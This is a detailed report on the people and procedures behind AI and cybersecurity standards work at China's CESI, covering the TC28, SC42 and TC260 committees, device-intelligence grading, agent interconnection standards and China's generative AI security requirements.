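# The people who lead AI standards work at the China Electronics Standardization Institute (CESI)

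## CESI's presidents and the power of its secretariats

The China Electronics Standardization Institute (CESI) is a state research institute in Beijing that works on technical standards for electronics, software, artificial intelligence and cybersecurity. It belongs to China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT). A president (院长, sometimes translated as "director") heads the institute, with several vice presidents below.

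Much of CESI's influence comes from running the secretariats of the national committees for information technology standards (TC28) and cybersecurity standards (TC260), and of TC28's AI subcommittee (China's SC42). A secretariat does a committee's daily work of handling proposals and drafts, calling meetings and organising ballots. The committees answer to the Standardization Administration of China (SAC), which manages national standards and is part of the State Administration for Market Regulation (SAMR).

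CESI dates from 1963. It began by developing single standards and later added testing, calibration, certification, training and industry research, according to *China Electronics Standardization institute(CESI)*, a profile on an industrial platform run by UNIDO, a United Nations agency. So the people who prepare a standard may work at the same institute as people who test products against it. For example, to get China's new cybersecurity label for internet-connected cameras, manufacturers test their cameras against a TC260 guide and then file the paperwork on CESI's online platform, according to SESEC's *China Standardisation Newsletter* (2026). (SESEC, the Seconded European Standardisation Expert in China, follows Chinese standards for European organisations.) CESI is also still gaining secretariats. In March 2026 MIIT set up a 71-member committee for green and low-carbon industry standards,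 and CESI runs that secretariat too, according to the news site GMT8 Press (2026).

### GB, GB/T and GB/Z

A secretariat's importance depends on the type of document, which the governing rules identify by a code. The rules took effect on 1 March 2023 and appear in English in SESEC's *Administrative Measures for National Standards* (2022).

GB marks a mandatory national standard. Such standards protect health, life, property, national security and the environment, or meet basic needs of economic and social administration. Nobody may make, sell, import or provide products or services that do not meet them. GB/T marks a voluntary national standard, which the state encourages people to use, for instance in government procurement. GB/Z marks a non-binding guidance document for technology that is still developing.

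For a mandatory national standard (GB), the responsible ministry proposes the project, organises the drafting, collects comments and arranges the technical review. It may hand the drafting and review to a committee, but *Analysis of the National Standards Management System and Mechanism* (2024) treats that work as technical advice, not delegated law-making. Che, Du and Pang, researchers at the China National Institute of Standardization, wrote the guide partly for secretariat staff. They explain that the committee is the main author of a voluntary national standard (GB/T). A secretariat therefore has more to do on voluntary standards than on mandatory ones.

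CESI's role matters more if non-binding documents have consequences, and SESEC argues that they increasingly do. SAC prominently launched two series of non-binding GB/Z documents on AI in 2026. SESEC expects such documents to lead more often to formal standards, such as GB/Ts, and perhaps to market-access requirements.

### One standard from proposal to publication

One of those two series, GB/Z 177-2026, grades the intelligence of AI devices such as phones, computers, smart glasses and car cockpits. It has four levels, L1 to L4, but leaves L4 undefined until the technology matures. TC28 manages seven of the nine parts, and a committee for audio and video equipment manages the other two, on televisions and glasses. The project was approved in June 2025, and MIIT, SAMR and the Ministry of Commerce published the series on 8 May 2026.

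SESEC gives those two dates but doesn't describe the votes between them. The steps below are the usual ones for a voluntary standard, because the 2022 measures contain no separate procedure for guidance documents. The measures also assign most tasks to "the technical committee" as a whole, so the secretariat's share is inferred here from its job of running the committee's daily work.

A standard starts as a proposal, which government bodies, companies, associations and individual citizens may all send to a committee. An early suggestion can be little more than a title and a reason, but the formal application needs a completed form and a draft text. The secretariat can receive the idea, help turn it into an application and put it before the committee. It cannot submit the application on its own authority, because all committee members vote first, as Che and colleagues explain. The industry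 department that supervises the committee, which for TC28 is MIIT, then reviews the application.

SAC decides whether the project goes ahead. A specialist review body checks the paperwork and looks for overlap with existing standards, then convenes experts to judge the project's policy fit and technical merit. SAC posts the project for public comment, generally for at least 30 days. SAC issues a project plan if it agrees and must give reasons if it refuses.

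The committee next forms a drafting group, which the measures require to be "professional and broadly representative", and registers it with SAC. This is probably where a secretariat has the most discretion, because whoever helps assemble the group influences which companies write the first full text. The organisation that leads the drafting also has power. In TC260, under procedural rules that SESEC translated, it arranges tests of whether the draft works in practice and reports on them to the secretariat.

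The timetable gives more influence to the people involved early. A voluntary standard has 18 months from project plan to submission for approval, with one possible extension of six months, while a mandatory standard has 24 months and one extension of up to 12. Che and colleagues therefore advise committees to do their technical comparisons and testing before they apply for a project. If committees follow this advice, much of the substance will exist before SAC's public notice appears, when the proposer and the secretariat know far more about the draft than anyone outside. GB/Z 177 went from approval to publication in about eleven months, which suggests that much of its text was ready early.

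The draft then goes out for comment, generally for at least 60 days. The public can read it online, and the committee sends it to every member. The drafting group accepts each comment in full, in part or not at all, and must explain any rejection. A secretariat can press for replies and keep accurate records, but it doesn't decide how to answer the comments.

Committee members decide whether the draft passes. Since the 2022 reform, they have had to do so at a meeting, in person or online, and can no longer decide by correspondence. Article 20 of the separate rules on technical committees governs the vote. The 2022 measures set a three-quarters majority only for the expert groups that review a draft where no committee exists. Che and colleagues explain that the regulator set a higher threshold for these groups because they reach agreement more easily than a full committee. The threshold for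 TC28 is therefore below three-quarters, though neither the measures nor Che and colleagues give the exact figure.

An expert group excludes the people who drafted the standard, but committee members who helped draft the text can take part in the review and vote. A CESI employee with a seat on TC28 could therefore vote on a draft he or she had helped write. Everyone present signs the minutes, so a secretariat would find it hard to alter the result afterwards. A draft that fails goes back for changes, and if agreement proves impossible, the committee can apply to end the project.

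A draft that passes then needs approval from MIIT and SAC. The committee assembles a file with the text, explanatory notes, comments and minutes, and suggests a date for the standard to take effect. MIIT reviews the file. SAC's review body checks the procedure, the wording and the consistency with laws and other standards, and SAC approves, numbers and issues the document. After publication, SAC's official interpretations have the same force as the text, though SAC may let a committee answer narrower technical questions. The committee also reviews each standard, normally within five years, and recommends whether to keep, revise or repeal it.

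### Choosing the voters

Even without a vote of its own, a secretariat can influence who sits on a committee and votes. The Shenzhen Administration for Market Regulation's *如何申报国家级 TC 委员*, a guide to applying for a seat on a national committee, says that employers recommend applicants. The secretariat then assesses the candidates, sometimes with outside experts, and submits a proposed list for approval. SAC makes the final decision. The submission also includes a draft charter, draft working rules for the secretariat and a plan of the standards the committee intends to develop. Members usually serve five-year terms, so one round of selection affects many ballots.

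The guide is a weaker source than the measures because it draws on a social media account and tells readers to follow the actual call for applications where the two differ. It says that members in turn supervise the chair, the secretary-general and the secretariat, including how the committee spends its money. SAC also evaluates committees regularly and publishes the results, as SESEC (2023) noted when SAC announced that year's round.

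CESI's own ministry, MIIT, is probably the tighter constraint. MIIT administers TC28, reviews its applications and finished drafts, supplies its chair and owns the institute that runs its secretariat. A CESI president who favoured an AI standard that MIIT disliked would have to get it through both reviews by his own employer. Outsiders can therefore rarely tell whether a TC28 priority began with CESI or with the ministry. This arrangement is common. Che and colleagues estimate that SAC has entrusted about two-thirds of all technical committees to industry departments. TC260 has a different balance because an official of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, chairs it.

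### The president and the party secretary

Yang Xudong was president of CESI when he presented TC28's work report at a plenary meeting in Beijing on 15 July 2025. According to SESEC's (2025) summary, the report covered hardware, software, electronics, emerging technologies and "future industries". TC28 had by then overseen more than 1,600 national standards and contributed to more than 100 international ones. Yang said TC28 would keep refining its system of standards, deepening cooperation and improving its organisation.

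The summary of Yang's report does not single out AI, so readers can learn little from it about what a CESI president thinks about AI. The calls for AI standards at that meeting came from two government officials. MIIT vice minister Xiong Jijun wanted faster work on crucial standards in several areas, including AI, and Wang Yuhuan of SAMR asked for more forward-looking research on AI and brain-computer interfaces. Yang was reporting on a programme as head of the secretariat, and it would be a mistake to read a personal position into the report.

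He may have left CESI since. On 27 March 2026, a Yang Xudong attended a planning symposium in Wuhan as director of MIIT's Electronic Information Department, according to GMT8 Press' *The "Fifteenth Five-Year Plan" Electronic Information Manufacturing Industry Planning Symposium* (2026). The name, ministry and field match, but that report does not mention CESI, and no official biography or appointment notice has confirmed that the two are the same man.

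At an earlier meeting, on 3 February 2026, the same department reviewed the past year's standards work. Two vice presidents, Fan Kefeng and Guo Nan, represented CESI, and SESEC's *MIIT Reviewed Electronic Information Standardization for 2025* (2026) names no president. This is only weak evidence that Yang had moved, since presidents do send deputies to meetings. If he did move, he went from running secretariats to directing a department that oversees their work. CESI and 23 national committees reported to it at the February meeting. Yang's successor, if he has one, is unconfirmed. SESEC's accounts of TC28's meetings in May and June 2026 mention only vice presidents from CESI.

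The other senior post is party secretary, the head of the institute's Communist Party organisation. In August 2024, Yang Jianjun was both party secretary and deputy director, a post this report calls vice president. Nimish (2024), in *China's First AI Standardization Research Institute Established in Beijing E-Town*, lists him among the guests at the opening of a new Beijing institute for AI standards, but reports no remarks by him. Whether he still holds either post is unconfirmed.

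His double title shows that, at least in 2024, the party secretary was not also the president. Neither the title nor CESI's published profile shows how the two divided decisions on staff, money or standards. These accounts also don't name the body that appoints either of them, though CESI's position directly under MIIT suggests that the ministry's leadership does.

### TC28's new leadership in 2026

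The evidence for TC28 is much stronger. The committee opened its fifth term in Beijing on 29 May 2026 with 114 members, and SAMR kept CESI as the secretariat in its notice approving the renewal. SESEC's *SAC/TC 28 Announces New Term at 2026 First Standards Week* (2026) lists Xiong Jijun, the MIIT vice minister, as chair. One of the vice chairs, Liu Hongsheng, directs SAC's department for technical standards. MIIT, which reviews TC28's drafts, and SAC, which approves them, are therefore both represented in its leadership.

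The new secretary-general is Liu Xiangang, a CESI vice president who previously worked on cybersecurity standards. Fan Kefeng held the post in July 2025 and was still a CESI vice president in mid-May 2026, when he spoke at a meeting of TC28's cloud computing subcommittee. There is no published explanation for the change, and no reason to think Fan was demoted, since he kept his rank.

Liu used the opening meeting to report on the 2026 work plan and the list of standards to develop or apply first. The officials above him set the broader direction. SAC's head, Deng Zhiyong, asked for stronger standards on AI, cloud computing and harmful content, early research on model testing, and Chinese leadership of international AI standards. Xiong wanted companies to lead key standards and asked the committee to check how standards work in practice and use the results to revise them. TC28 also set up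 two working groups, one on embodied intelligence (AI in robots and other physical machines).

Liu's office turns those instructions into projects. It can move a proposal up the queue, press a drafting group to finish, and decide when a text is ready to go to the members. The 114 members, MIIT and SAC then decide whether the text becomes a national standard.

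## Fan Kefeng, Dong Jian and the AI standards staff

Most detailed work on AI standards happens in TC28's AI subcommittee, China's SC42. CESI's best-documented staff in this field are Fan Kefeng, Dong Jian and Yang Lei.

Fan is the most senior. He opened SC42's plenary meeting in July 2025 as a CESI vice president and secretary-general of TC28, according to SESEC's *Report on SAC/SC42 Plenary Meeting 2025* (2025). Liu Xiangang had taken over as secretary-general by 1 June 2026, but Fan was still a vice president. Liu was CESI's president by 30 October 2026, according to MIIT's *中国电子技术标准化研究院工会第十届会员代表大会第一次会议召开* (2026), a notice about a staff union meeting. Yang Xudong held that post in 2025.

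Dong Jian was director of CESI's Information Technology Research Center in June 2026, according to SESEC's *Summary of China's SAC/TC28 Standards Week of 2026*. Yang Lei (not the former president of the same name) was the centre's deputy director in December 2025, according to SESEC's *SAC/SC42(Artificial Intelligence) Second Standards Week in December 2025*.

Fan Kefeng, Dong Jian and Yang Lei are listed as contributors to CESI's *Artificial Intelligence Standardization White Paper (2021 Edition)*. The list shows that they were involved in this work by 2021, but not which passages they wrote or agreed with. The paper lists China's existing and planned AI standards and describes uses of AI in fields such as mass surveillance and logistics. CESI published its first *Artificial Intelligence Standardization White Paper* in 2018. In *Chinese Interests Take a Big Seat at the AI Governance Table*,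 Ding, Triolo and Sacks (2018) connected that earlier paper to a national plan to shape how AI is governed and to lead in many areas of AI by 2030.

### The case for a domestic AI industry

Fan and Yang Lei gave their fullest public account of Chinese AI at SC42's Standards Week, held from 24 to 26 December 2025. More than 400 people from government, industry and universities attended. Yang Lei spoke at the plenary meeting on the first day, and Fan spoke at the general assembly on the second. SESEC merged the two talks in its *Report on the Second Standards Week of SAC/TC28/SC42* (2025), so only some of the arguments are attributed to a named speaker.

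Yang Lei argued that Chinese developers had long relied on chips, models and testing methods from abroad. According to SESEC, he called this an "open-loop AI ecosystem". He said strong Chinese models such as DeepSeek and a growing domestic hardware industry were moving China towards a closed loop, in which Chinese organisations would supply the chips, models, systems and tests.

Tests are the part of that list that a standards institute can supply itself. A benchmark determines which qualities count when a buyer compares two chips or two models. CESI also has an institutional interest in tests because it develops and maintains aiconntest, an open-source platform for checking whether AI software and hardware work together. SESEC lists improvements to aiconntest among SC42's plans for 2026, along with a test bed for checking products against the standards.

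Yang Lei said that China's general-purpose models rely largely on high-quality datasets from overseas, plus a limited amount of Chinese text from public sources such as online encyclopedias and forums. Good Chinese data is scarce, which is also an obstacle for developers of industry-specific models. A model could therefore run on Chinese chips and pass Chinese tests but still get much of its ability from foreign data.

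TC28 has begun to work on this. On 1 June 2026, more than 50 experts from CESI, Beihang University and industry discussed a draft guide to building industrial datasets, covering how to collect data, judge its quality and improve it over time. Such a guide could help a steelmaker turn its records into usable training data, but it would do less to relieve the shortage of good general Chinese text.

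AI chip standards are another gap. Chen (2021) reported in *落实“人工智能+”，人工智能芯片标准化是关键* that they lagged behind the technology, and that the industry suffered from incompatible specifications and destructive competition among similar low-end products. Four years later, experts in SC42's working groups still described AI chips as immature and fast-changing, and chose to write non-binding guidance documents (GB/Z), mainly to help different types of chip work together.

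On 1 June 2026, Dong Jian chaired a session of the CLink working group, which is writing common rules for high-speed connections between processors. Large AI models run on many chips at once, so the speed at which those chips exchange data limits what the whole system can do. The group had begun drafting two documents, one on general principles and one on "superpods", large groups of chips that work together as one system. A third document, on connections between AI accelerators, the specialised chips that do most of the calculation, had reached supporting tests.

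Huawei, ZTE, the chip designer Moore Threads and the retailer JD.com were among the companies at the session. Fan attended, as did Jin Lei, who heads the electronic systems division in MIIT's electronics department. The group's stated aim is "autonomous and controllable" computing infrastructure, which closely matches Yang Lei's closed loop. But SESEC attributes no remarks to Dong, and chairing a session is weak evidence of a personal opinion. Dong Jian is also a common name, so a statement attributed to a Dong Jian with no mention of CESI may be someone else's.

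### A list of 344 standards

SC42 is large for a subcommittee. In July 2025 it had 62 expert members, 602 member companies and 27 working groups. Together with a national coordinating group for AI standards, it keeps a list of the standards that China's AI industry is supposed to need. The list grew quickly in the second half of 2025, as SESEC reported:

| | July 2025 | December 2025 | Increase |
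|---|---|---|---|
| National standards | 83 | 136 | 53 |
| Sector standards | 197 | 208 | 11 |
| Total | 280 | 344 | 64 |

Sector standards apply to one industry, and the responsible ministry issues them. More than four-fifths of the additions were national standards, so most of the documents SC42 added apply across industries.

SESEC's December report describes the 344 standards as planned. Its July report gives the same figure for national standards, 83, but describes them as already published, alongside 53 published sector standards. Both can be right only if the July list left out every national standard then in draft. The July report names many such drafts, so one of the two descriptions is probably imprecise.

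Government bodies give lower counts than 344. China had issued more than 40 national AI standards since the start of 2025, according to SAC figures from June 2026 in TMTPost's *2025年至今中国已经研制发布40余项人工智能国家标准*. In August 2026, Xin Guobin, a vice minister at MIIT, said China had formulated nearly 200 key AI standards, according to the People's Government of Hunan Province's *China Has Formulated Nearly 200 Key Standards for AI Sector* (2026).

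The list is also nearly seven times as long as the official target. SC42 works mainly from MIIT's *Guidelines for the Construction of a Comprehensive Standardization System* (2024), which set a target of at least 50 national and sector standards by 2026. The extra projects probably reflect demand from companies and ministries, and perhaps also CESI's interest in having more standards to manage.

### Grading AI devices

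The grading of AI devices is the best example of a complaint by Fan and Yang Lei leading to a published document. In December 2025 both called the grading work critical. They agreed that China's market for AI consumer goods had no common scale of intelligence. As a result, companies competed without rules, and buyers struggled to tell how intelligent a product was.

By then the remedy was nearly finished. SC42 had nine draft parts in final approval, the last stage before publication. Part 1 was a reference framework, Part 2 set general requirements, and the other seven applied these to mobile devices, computers, televisions, glasses, car cockpits, speakers and earphones. It isn't clear from the two men's talks who first proposed the project.

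The nine parts became GB/Z 177-2026 in May 2026. Its four levels are response (L1), tool (L2), assistant (L3) and collaborator (L4), which is still undefined. On 1 June more than 70 experts from CESI, two other research institutes and several companies reviewed the series. iFlytek, Huawei, UBTECH and Hisense gave feedback on products that the nine parts don't cover, including learning devices, smart watches, toys and projectors. The committee plans to extend the series to more products.

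The first test results came out on 17 July. ITHome's *人工智能终端智能化分级首批测试结果公布* (2026) reproduces them from a working group of the China Computer Industry Association. All 11 mobile devices received L3, the highest level a product can currently reach. They included devices from Huawei, Lenovo, Motorola, Honor, vivo, OPPO and Xiaomi.

The grade therefore doesn't help a buyer choose between those phones, which is a poor start for a scale meant to help consumers compare products. But the manufacturers commissioned the tests and had good reason to send in their strongest devices, so lower grades may appear once ordinary products are tested. The scale may also distinguish between the top devices once L4 is defined.

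The grades could be more useful for catching products that barely use AI. SAC presented the standard as a way to identify "fake-intelligent" products and support industrial policy, according to TMTPost. Zhang and Gong (2026), in *划定人工智能终端“聪明标尺”*, want the government also to link the grades to its trade-in programme for consumer goods. Both work at a research institute under China's main economic planning agency. They also warn that some smaller companies are slow to adapt to the standard, and call for a common testing platform.

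If subsidies came to depend on a grade, companies would have a strong reason to seek one even though the document is non-binding. Two other developments could also encourage them to do so. *“具人智能”来了！* (Zhang, 2026) reported in September that AI devices may carry labels in future. At the December meeting, experts on the project said the guidance documents might later become voluntary or even mandatory national standards.

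A high grade is weak evidence that a phone is safe. Zhang and Gong ask for clear graded requirements on data security and privacy, which suggests that the first version lacks them or leaves them vague. A phone graded L3 may be a capable assistant and still protect its owner's messages poorly.

### Connecting AI agents

SC42's other prominent series of 2026, GB/Z 185-2026, is meant to let AI agents from different companies work together. Agents are systems that can make decisions and carry out tasks with some independence. Zhao (2026), in *《人工智能 智能体互联》系列7项国家标准发布*, lists seven parts, beginning with an overall architecture. The other six cover identity codes for agents, a management system that verifies them, descriptions of what agents can do, ways for agents to find each other, interaction between agents, and the use of outside tools.

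CESI led the drafting with more than 30 organisations, including Huawei and Tsinghua University, according to Science and Technology Daily's *《人工智能 智能体互联》系列8项国家标准正式发布* (2026). The newspaper counts eight documents but names the same seven subjects as the regulator. CESI launched a joint initiative on agent protocols with more than 80 organisations at the World AI Conference in 2025. A first group of pilot users followed in December, and the finished series came out by early June 2026. Gathering many of the future users before the standard existed probably made agreement easier.

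Part of the official case for the series is that companies can reuse standard components, write less custom code and get products to market sooner. Common identity checks and a record of each agent's actions also matter for safety. If an agent makes an unauthorised payment, for example, investigators first need to know which agent it was and who operates it.

At a July 2026 meeting to promote the series, Liu Xiangang, then still a vice president, said SC42 would fill gaps in the basic standards, including those for auditing agents and for trade between them. That work is unfinished. Zhou (2026), in *工业和信息化部：依托标准牵引智能体技术创新*, reports that SC42 had by then issued the first nodes for the identity-code system, so companies could begin connecting their agents before there was a national standard for auditing what the agents did. TC260, the cybersecurity committee, is writing its own rules for agents,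 which may cover some of that gap.

### Where safety stands

Fan and Yang Lei's programme seems to put industrial use first. SESEC groups SC42's plans for 2026 under three aims: bringing AI into industry, making AI software and hardware work together, and taking part in international standards. Risk management appears only under the third, as one of the subjects on which China wants to lead an international standard. Ten of the 12 working groups that SC42 formed in 2024 deal with industrial applications. CESI's *National AI Standardization Work Report* (2025), its slides for the July 2025 meeting, also referred to a rethinking of "excessive regulation" abroad.

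The priorities also come from MIIT, which oversees CESI. Du Guangda, a deputy head of the ministry's science and technology department, opened the December general assembly by calling for standards that support AI in industry. An AI programme run from CESI would probably emphasise this whoever presented it.

Even so, SC42 does produce safety standards. GB/T 46347-2025, published in October 2025, sets out how to assess an organisation's ability to manage AI risks. Its description of the risk management process draws on an international standard, ISO/IEC 23894, but the rest is original. It defines levels of risk, the elements of a risk and the capabilities needed to manage risks, and it includes a quantitative method for rating an AI product. Developers, users and outside assessors can all apply the standard.

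The project number of GB/T 46347 dates from 2023, so the standard took roughly two years, compared with about eleven months for device grading. The difference doesn't by itself show that SC42 neglected the standard, because GB/T 46347 is a full voluntary standard, and guidance documents such as the grading series usually move faster. But companies are not known to receive any subsidy or label for using it.

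Safety is a smaller part of the large-model series, GB/T 45288. Its three parts cover general requirements, testing methods, and the maturity of the services that companies build on large models. CESI describes it as China's first national framework for evaluating such models, meant to ensure that their performance, safety and services comply with the law. It supports two existing sets of rules, on generative AI and on "deep synthesis", which includes deepfakes. A developer could use the series to show customers that its model works well and regulators that it is acceptable. SESEC dates publication to 29 December 2025, although in its July report it had already counted three such standards as published.

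SC42 had more safety work under way in July 2025. It was preparing a document on evaluating the "alignment" of large language models, meaning roughly how well their behaviour matches human intentions and values. It was also planning a standard for testing the trustworthiness of robots, one of five main robot standards, and its experts were discussing giving each humanoid robot a unique identification code so that people could trace it.

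A division of labour explains some of the apparent neglect of safety. SESEC's *Updates On China's AI Standardization in 2023* (2025) says that in 2023 TC260 was responsible for national standards on AI security and safety, while SC42 covered a wide range of technical subjects, including trustworthiness. SC42's staff could therefore care a great deal about safety and still give it little room in their plans. But trustworthiness and risk management belong to SC42, and they still receive less prominence than industrial use.

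The trustworthy AI section of SESEC's December report shows the imbalance. It describes two standards, and only GB/T 46347 is about risk. The other is a planned model for rating how far a company has adopted AI, covering its strategy, resources, applications, management and efficiency. Huawei and Alibaba Cloud are among the companies leading that project. The model may well help companies use AI competently, but a company could score highly without its systems being especially safe.

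SESEC does not attribute this section to Fan or Yang Lei by name. The remarks it does attribute to one or both of them concern domestic supply, training data and device grading. The industry-first reading is therefore well supported as a description of SC42's programme, but there is almost no evidence that it describes what the two men personally think about AI risk.

SC42's own trustworthy AI group had a livelier meeting in December 2025, mostly about a proposal for a national standard on the risks of generative AI. Drafters from Alibaba Cloud had borrowed the framework of an international document that China is leading, but they expected to change the technical content substantially for Chinese conditions. Most of the Chinese experts supported the proposal. Many wanted to publish the standard before the international version was ready, partly to set early rules for generative AI and gain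 a first-mover advantage.

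## The cybersecurity standards staff and their part in AI security rules

TC260, the cybersecurity committee, is responsible for China's national AI security standards. CESI has less control there than in TC28 or SC42. It runs the secretariat, but the chair in March 2026 was Wang Jingtao, a deputy director of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), according to SESEC's *Agenda of SAC/TC260 First Standards Week of 2026* (2026).

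The CAC also regulates generative AI, and TC260's standards often supply the technical detail for its rules. CESI's cybersecurity staff therefore spend much of their time on the CAC's priorities, although they work for MIIT.

### The secretary-general and the cybersecurity centre

SESEC reported that Yang Xudong, then TC260's secretary-general, gave a keynote at the committee's meetings in Kunming in September 2025. He had been CESI's president two months earlier, so the head of the institute was probably running TC260's secretariat himself. In TC28, a vice president held the equivalent post. Yang's keynote seems to have been about China's practice in cybersecurity standards, and SESEC attributes no remarks on generative AI to him.

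The present secretary-general is unconfirmed. If CESI's president automatically holds the post, it is now Liu Xiangang's, but the only secretary-general post he is confirmed to hold is TC28's, which SESEC's *SACTC28 5th Committee Roster* (2026) lists.

The head of CESI's cybersecurity research centre is also unconfirmed. It may be Yao Xiangzhen or Shangguan Xiaoli, but neither has a confirmed post there in 2026. Liu worked on cybersecurity standards before he took over TC28's secretariat, but his exact posts and dates in that field are unconfirmed. None of the three has any confirmed public remarks on generative AI security, and the best evidence of their work is a list of drafters.

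### The generative AI requirements

*Basic security requirements for generative artificial intelligence service* (GB/T 45654-2025; SAMR and SAC, 2025) names Yao first among its more than 80 drafters and CESI first among its 41 drafting organisations. CNCERT, the national computer emergency response centre, is second, and the list also includes Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud and DeepSeek.

Yao is first on the list, a place that normally goes to the leader, so he probably led the drafting. The text doesn't give his employer or post, or show which requirements he favoured. Neither Shangguan nor Liu is listed.

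The standard came out on 25 April 2025 and took effect on 1 November. It begins with training data, requiring developers to check a random sample from a source, such as a website, before collecting from it. They cannot use the source if more than 5% of the sample is illegal or harmful. Developers who train on foreign data must combine it sensibly with Chinese data, which may be hard given the shortage of good Chinese data that Yang Lei described.

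The finished model must then produce acceptable content at least 90% of the time. A suggested test in an annex uses a bank of at least 2,000 questions, which the developer updates every month. The model should also refuse at least 95% of a set of questions it should not answer, and no more than 5% of a set it should. The second set includes questions about China's political system, history and ethnic groups, so a model can't pass by refusing every political question.

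Content is "acceptable" if it has none of 31 listed risks. The first eight concern violations of "core socialist values", including calls to overthrow the state, and nine more concern discrimination. The rest cover commercial violations, infringements of people's rights, and inaccurate or unhelpful answers in sensitive services such as medicine. The list leaves out help with building weapons and the loss of human control over AI, so a model could do well on these tests and still be dangerous in those ways.

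As a GB/T, the standard is voluntary, but according to its introduction, it supports the government's filing system for AI services that can influence public opinion or mobilise people. Companies that want to file such a service therefore have a strong reason to comply. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University that translated the standard, doubts that the stricter measures can be enforced, because Chinese AI companies compete fiercely and update their models quickly.

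CESI's secretariat also helped to test the requirements. On 28 April 2024, a year before publication, it held an information session to encourage companies to join trials of this standard and two others on generative AI, according to SESEC's *China’s Latest Progress on National Standards for Generative AI Security*. TC260 had no separate AI security group at the time. *China AI Laws and Regulations, policies and Standards 2023* (Xu, 2023) lists TC260's big data security group as responsible for AI.

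### The AI Safety Governance Framework

CESI's part in the *AI Safety Governance Framework*, TC260's best-known document on AI risk, is less clear. The framework is a non-binding guide to risks and possible countermeasures. TC260 led the first version, of September 2024. For version 2.0, released on 15 September 2025, CNCERT organised the drafting under the CAC's guidance, according to an official notice translated in Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*.

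Sheehan and Singer (2025) note in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* that many other organisations contributed, including Alibaba, Huawei and leading laboratories. CESI may well have been among them, but no CESI official is confirmed to have helped write either version of the framework. The experts who explained version 2.0 to the public also came from other institutions. *Framework seeks to keep AI in line* (Jiang, 2025) quotes Wang Yingchun of the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Hong Yanqing of the Beijing Institute of Technology.

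Version 2.0 covers the extreme risks that GB/T 45654 leaves out. It warns that terrorists could use AI to learn how to make nuclear, biological or chemical weapons, and that a future AI might compete with humans for control. One of its countermeasures is a "circuit breaker" that lets people stop a system in an emergency.

CESI becomes more important when TC260 turns such ideas into standards, because CESI runs the committee's daily work. CNCERT organised the framework, which grades AI risks by a system's level of intelligence, its use and the scale of that use, but a formal grading standard has to pass through TC260. Sheehan and Singer report that TC260 asked organisations to help draft one ten days after the framework's release. By April 2026 a draft method for grading the security of AI applications, apparently the same project, was out for comment.

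### The Zhuhai meetings

TC260 held its first Standards Week of 2026 in Zhuhai from 31 March to 3 April. Four of the eight plenary speeches were about AI security, according to SESEC's *TC260 Standards Week 2026*, and none of the four speakers came from CESI. One of them, Fang Binxing of the Chinese Academy of Engineering, proposed an insurance-like way to constrain AI agents.

CESI's speaker was vice president Guo Nan, who had 15 minutes to explain the mandatory standard GB 46864. SESEC's *Published National Standards Under TC260 as of Apr 2026* (2026) gives its full title as "Technical requirements for information sanitization of electronic products". The standard covers wiping data from devices, such as old phones that people sell or recycle. Guo's talk shows that CESI presents binding rules to industry, but his views on AI security are unknown.

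The secretariat closed the session by releasing five technical reports, on AI agents, smart driving, AI in industrial robots and machines, 6G, and satellite communication networks. The agenda doesn't list their authors. Reports like these can influence later standards by defining a problem before anyone has proposed a text, so the one on agents may matter more than its ten-minute slot suggests.

TC260 also set up a study group on international cybersecurity standards. Its chair, Lin Ning, is a senior standardization expert at CESI, according to SESEC's *SAC/TC260 First Standards Week of 2026* (2026). The group follows international developments, compares Chinese and international standards, and helps China make proposals abroad. Its stated tasks do not include adopting foreign standards, which fits Xu's observation in 2023 that the TC260 group responsible for AI security rarely adopted international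 standards. Lin's group could still help companies that sell in both markets by pointing out where Chinese rules differ from foreign ones.

### WG9, the new AI security group

The biggest change in Zhuhai was the launch of WG9, a working group on AI security. Its chair is Zhou Bowen, director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, so CESI doesn't lead TC260's main AI group. WG9 started with 89 member organisations, including the Chinese arms of Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Dell and Siemens. It surveys existing AI security standards, proposes a framework for new ones and develops them.

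The group's first meeting covered AI-written code, safe training data, the detection of AI-generated content and the protection of minors. More than 350 people from over 200 organisations attended its second meeting, in Shanghai on 12 and 13 May, and discussed 16 proposed standards, according to Trivium China's *China holds major AI safety standards meeting* (2026).

The third meeting took place on 18 July at Zhou's laboratory. Members voted on whether to send out for comment six guidance documents on the safe use of AI in broadcasting, education, finance, health, emergency management and government. The details of this meeting are less certain because they come from a self-published news digest, 每日新闻摘录 (2026), *重磅！六大领域 AI 安全标准即将公开征求意见*.

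Zhou has more influence than CESI's staff over what WG9 discusses, and he gave his own plenary speech on the future of AI security standards. CESI still runs the secretariat of the parent committee, TC260, which has to handle whatever WG9 produces. TC260's data security group also kept some AI work. Its proposals in Zhuhai included a guideline under which users would need no more than four clicks to stop a company from training on their data. GB/T 45654 already contains this limit.

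### Human-like AI services

Two of WG9's projects are mandatory standards. The first covers AI services that imitate human interaction, such as companion chatbots. The CAC published draft regulations on these services in December 2025 and wanted a standard written in parallel. The proposal has basic and enhanced requirements for data security, content safety and risk management.

Participants in Zhuhai disagreed about several parts of the proposal. They discussed how to prevent people from relying too much on AI, how to protect children, and how users could delete what a chatbot remembers about them. They also debated whether the proposal distinguished finely enough between types of service.

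The CAC issued the final regulations in April 2026, so the drafters now have to revise the standard substantially to match them. WG9's leaders expect approval for publication in April 2027. The regulator has settled the main questions, and the standards staff have to turn its decisions into requirements that companies can follow and inspectors can check.

### The mandatory standard for AI agents

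The second project, which the CAC proposed, sets basic security requirements for AI agents. It shows most clearly who does what in TC260. In April, SESEC identified China Mobile, the state-owned telecoms company, as the leader of the drafting. By July, CESI and CNCERT were leading it too, according to *全球首部智能体安全强制性国家标准正式立项* (Yi, 2026). CESI therefore helps write the text as well as running the committee's secretariat, while the CAC remains in charge.

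The standard would apply to agents that can use tools to carry out tasks, whether they run on a phone, on a computer or in the cloud. Developers would have to identify each agent, limit its access to systems and tools, protect its inputs and outputs, and keep logs of its actions. High-risk operations would need human involvement, and operators would have to be able to block abnormal behaviour and shut the agent down in an emergency.

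Some participants in Zhuhai objected that binding rules were premature because the definition of an agent was unclear, the technology was immature and early rules could hinder innovation.

The complaint about definitions is weaker than it was in April. Zhao Jingwu (2026) explains in *合理配置智能体应用中网络安全保护义务* that in May the CAC, MIIT and China's main economic planning agency jointly defined agents as systems that can perceive, remember, decide, interact and act autonomously. This definition is still broad, and companies may disagree about whether it covers a chatbot with one or two tools. But by July the standard focused on products and services offered to the public, which should exclude many internal and experimental systems.

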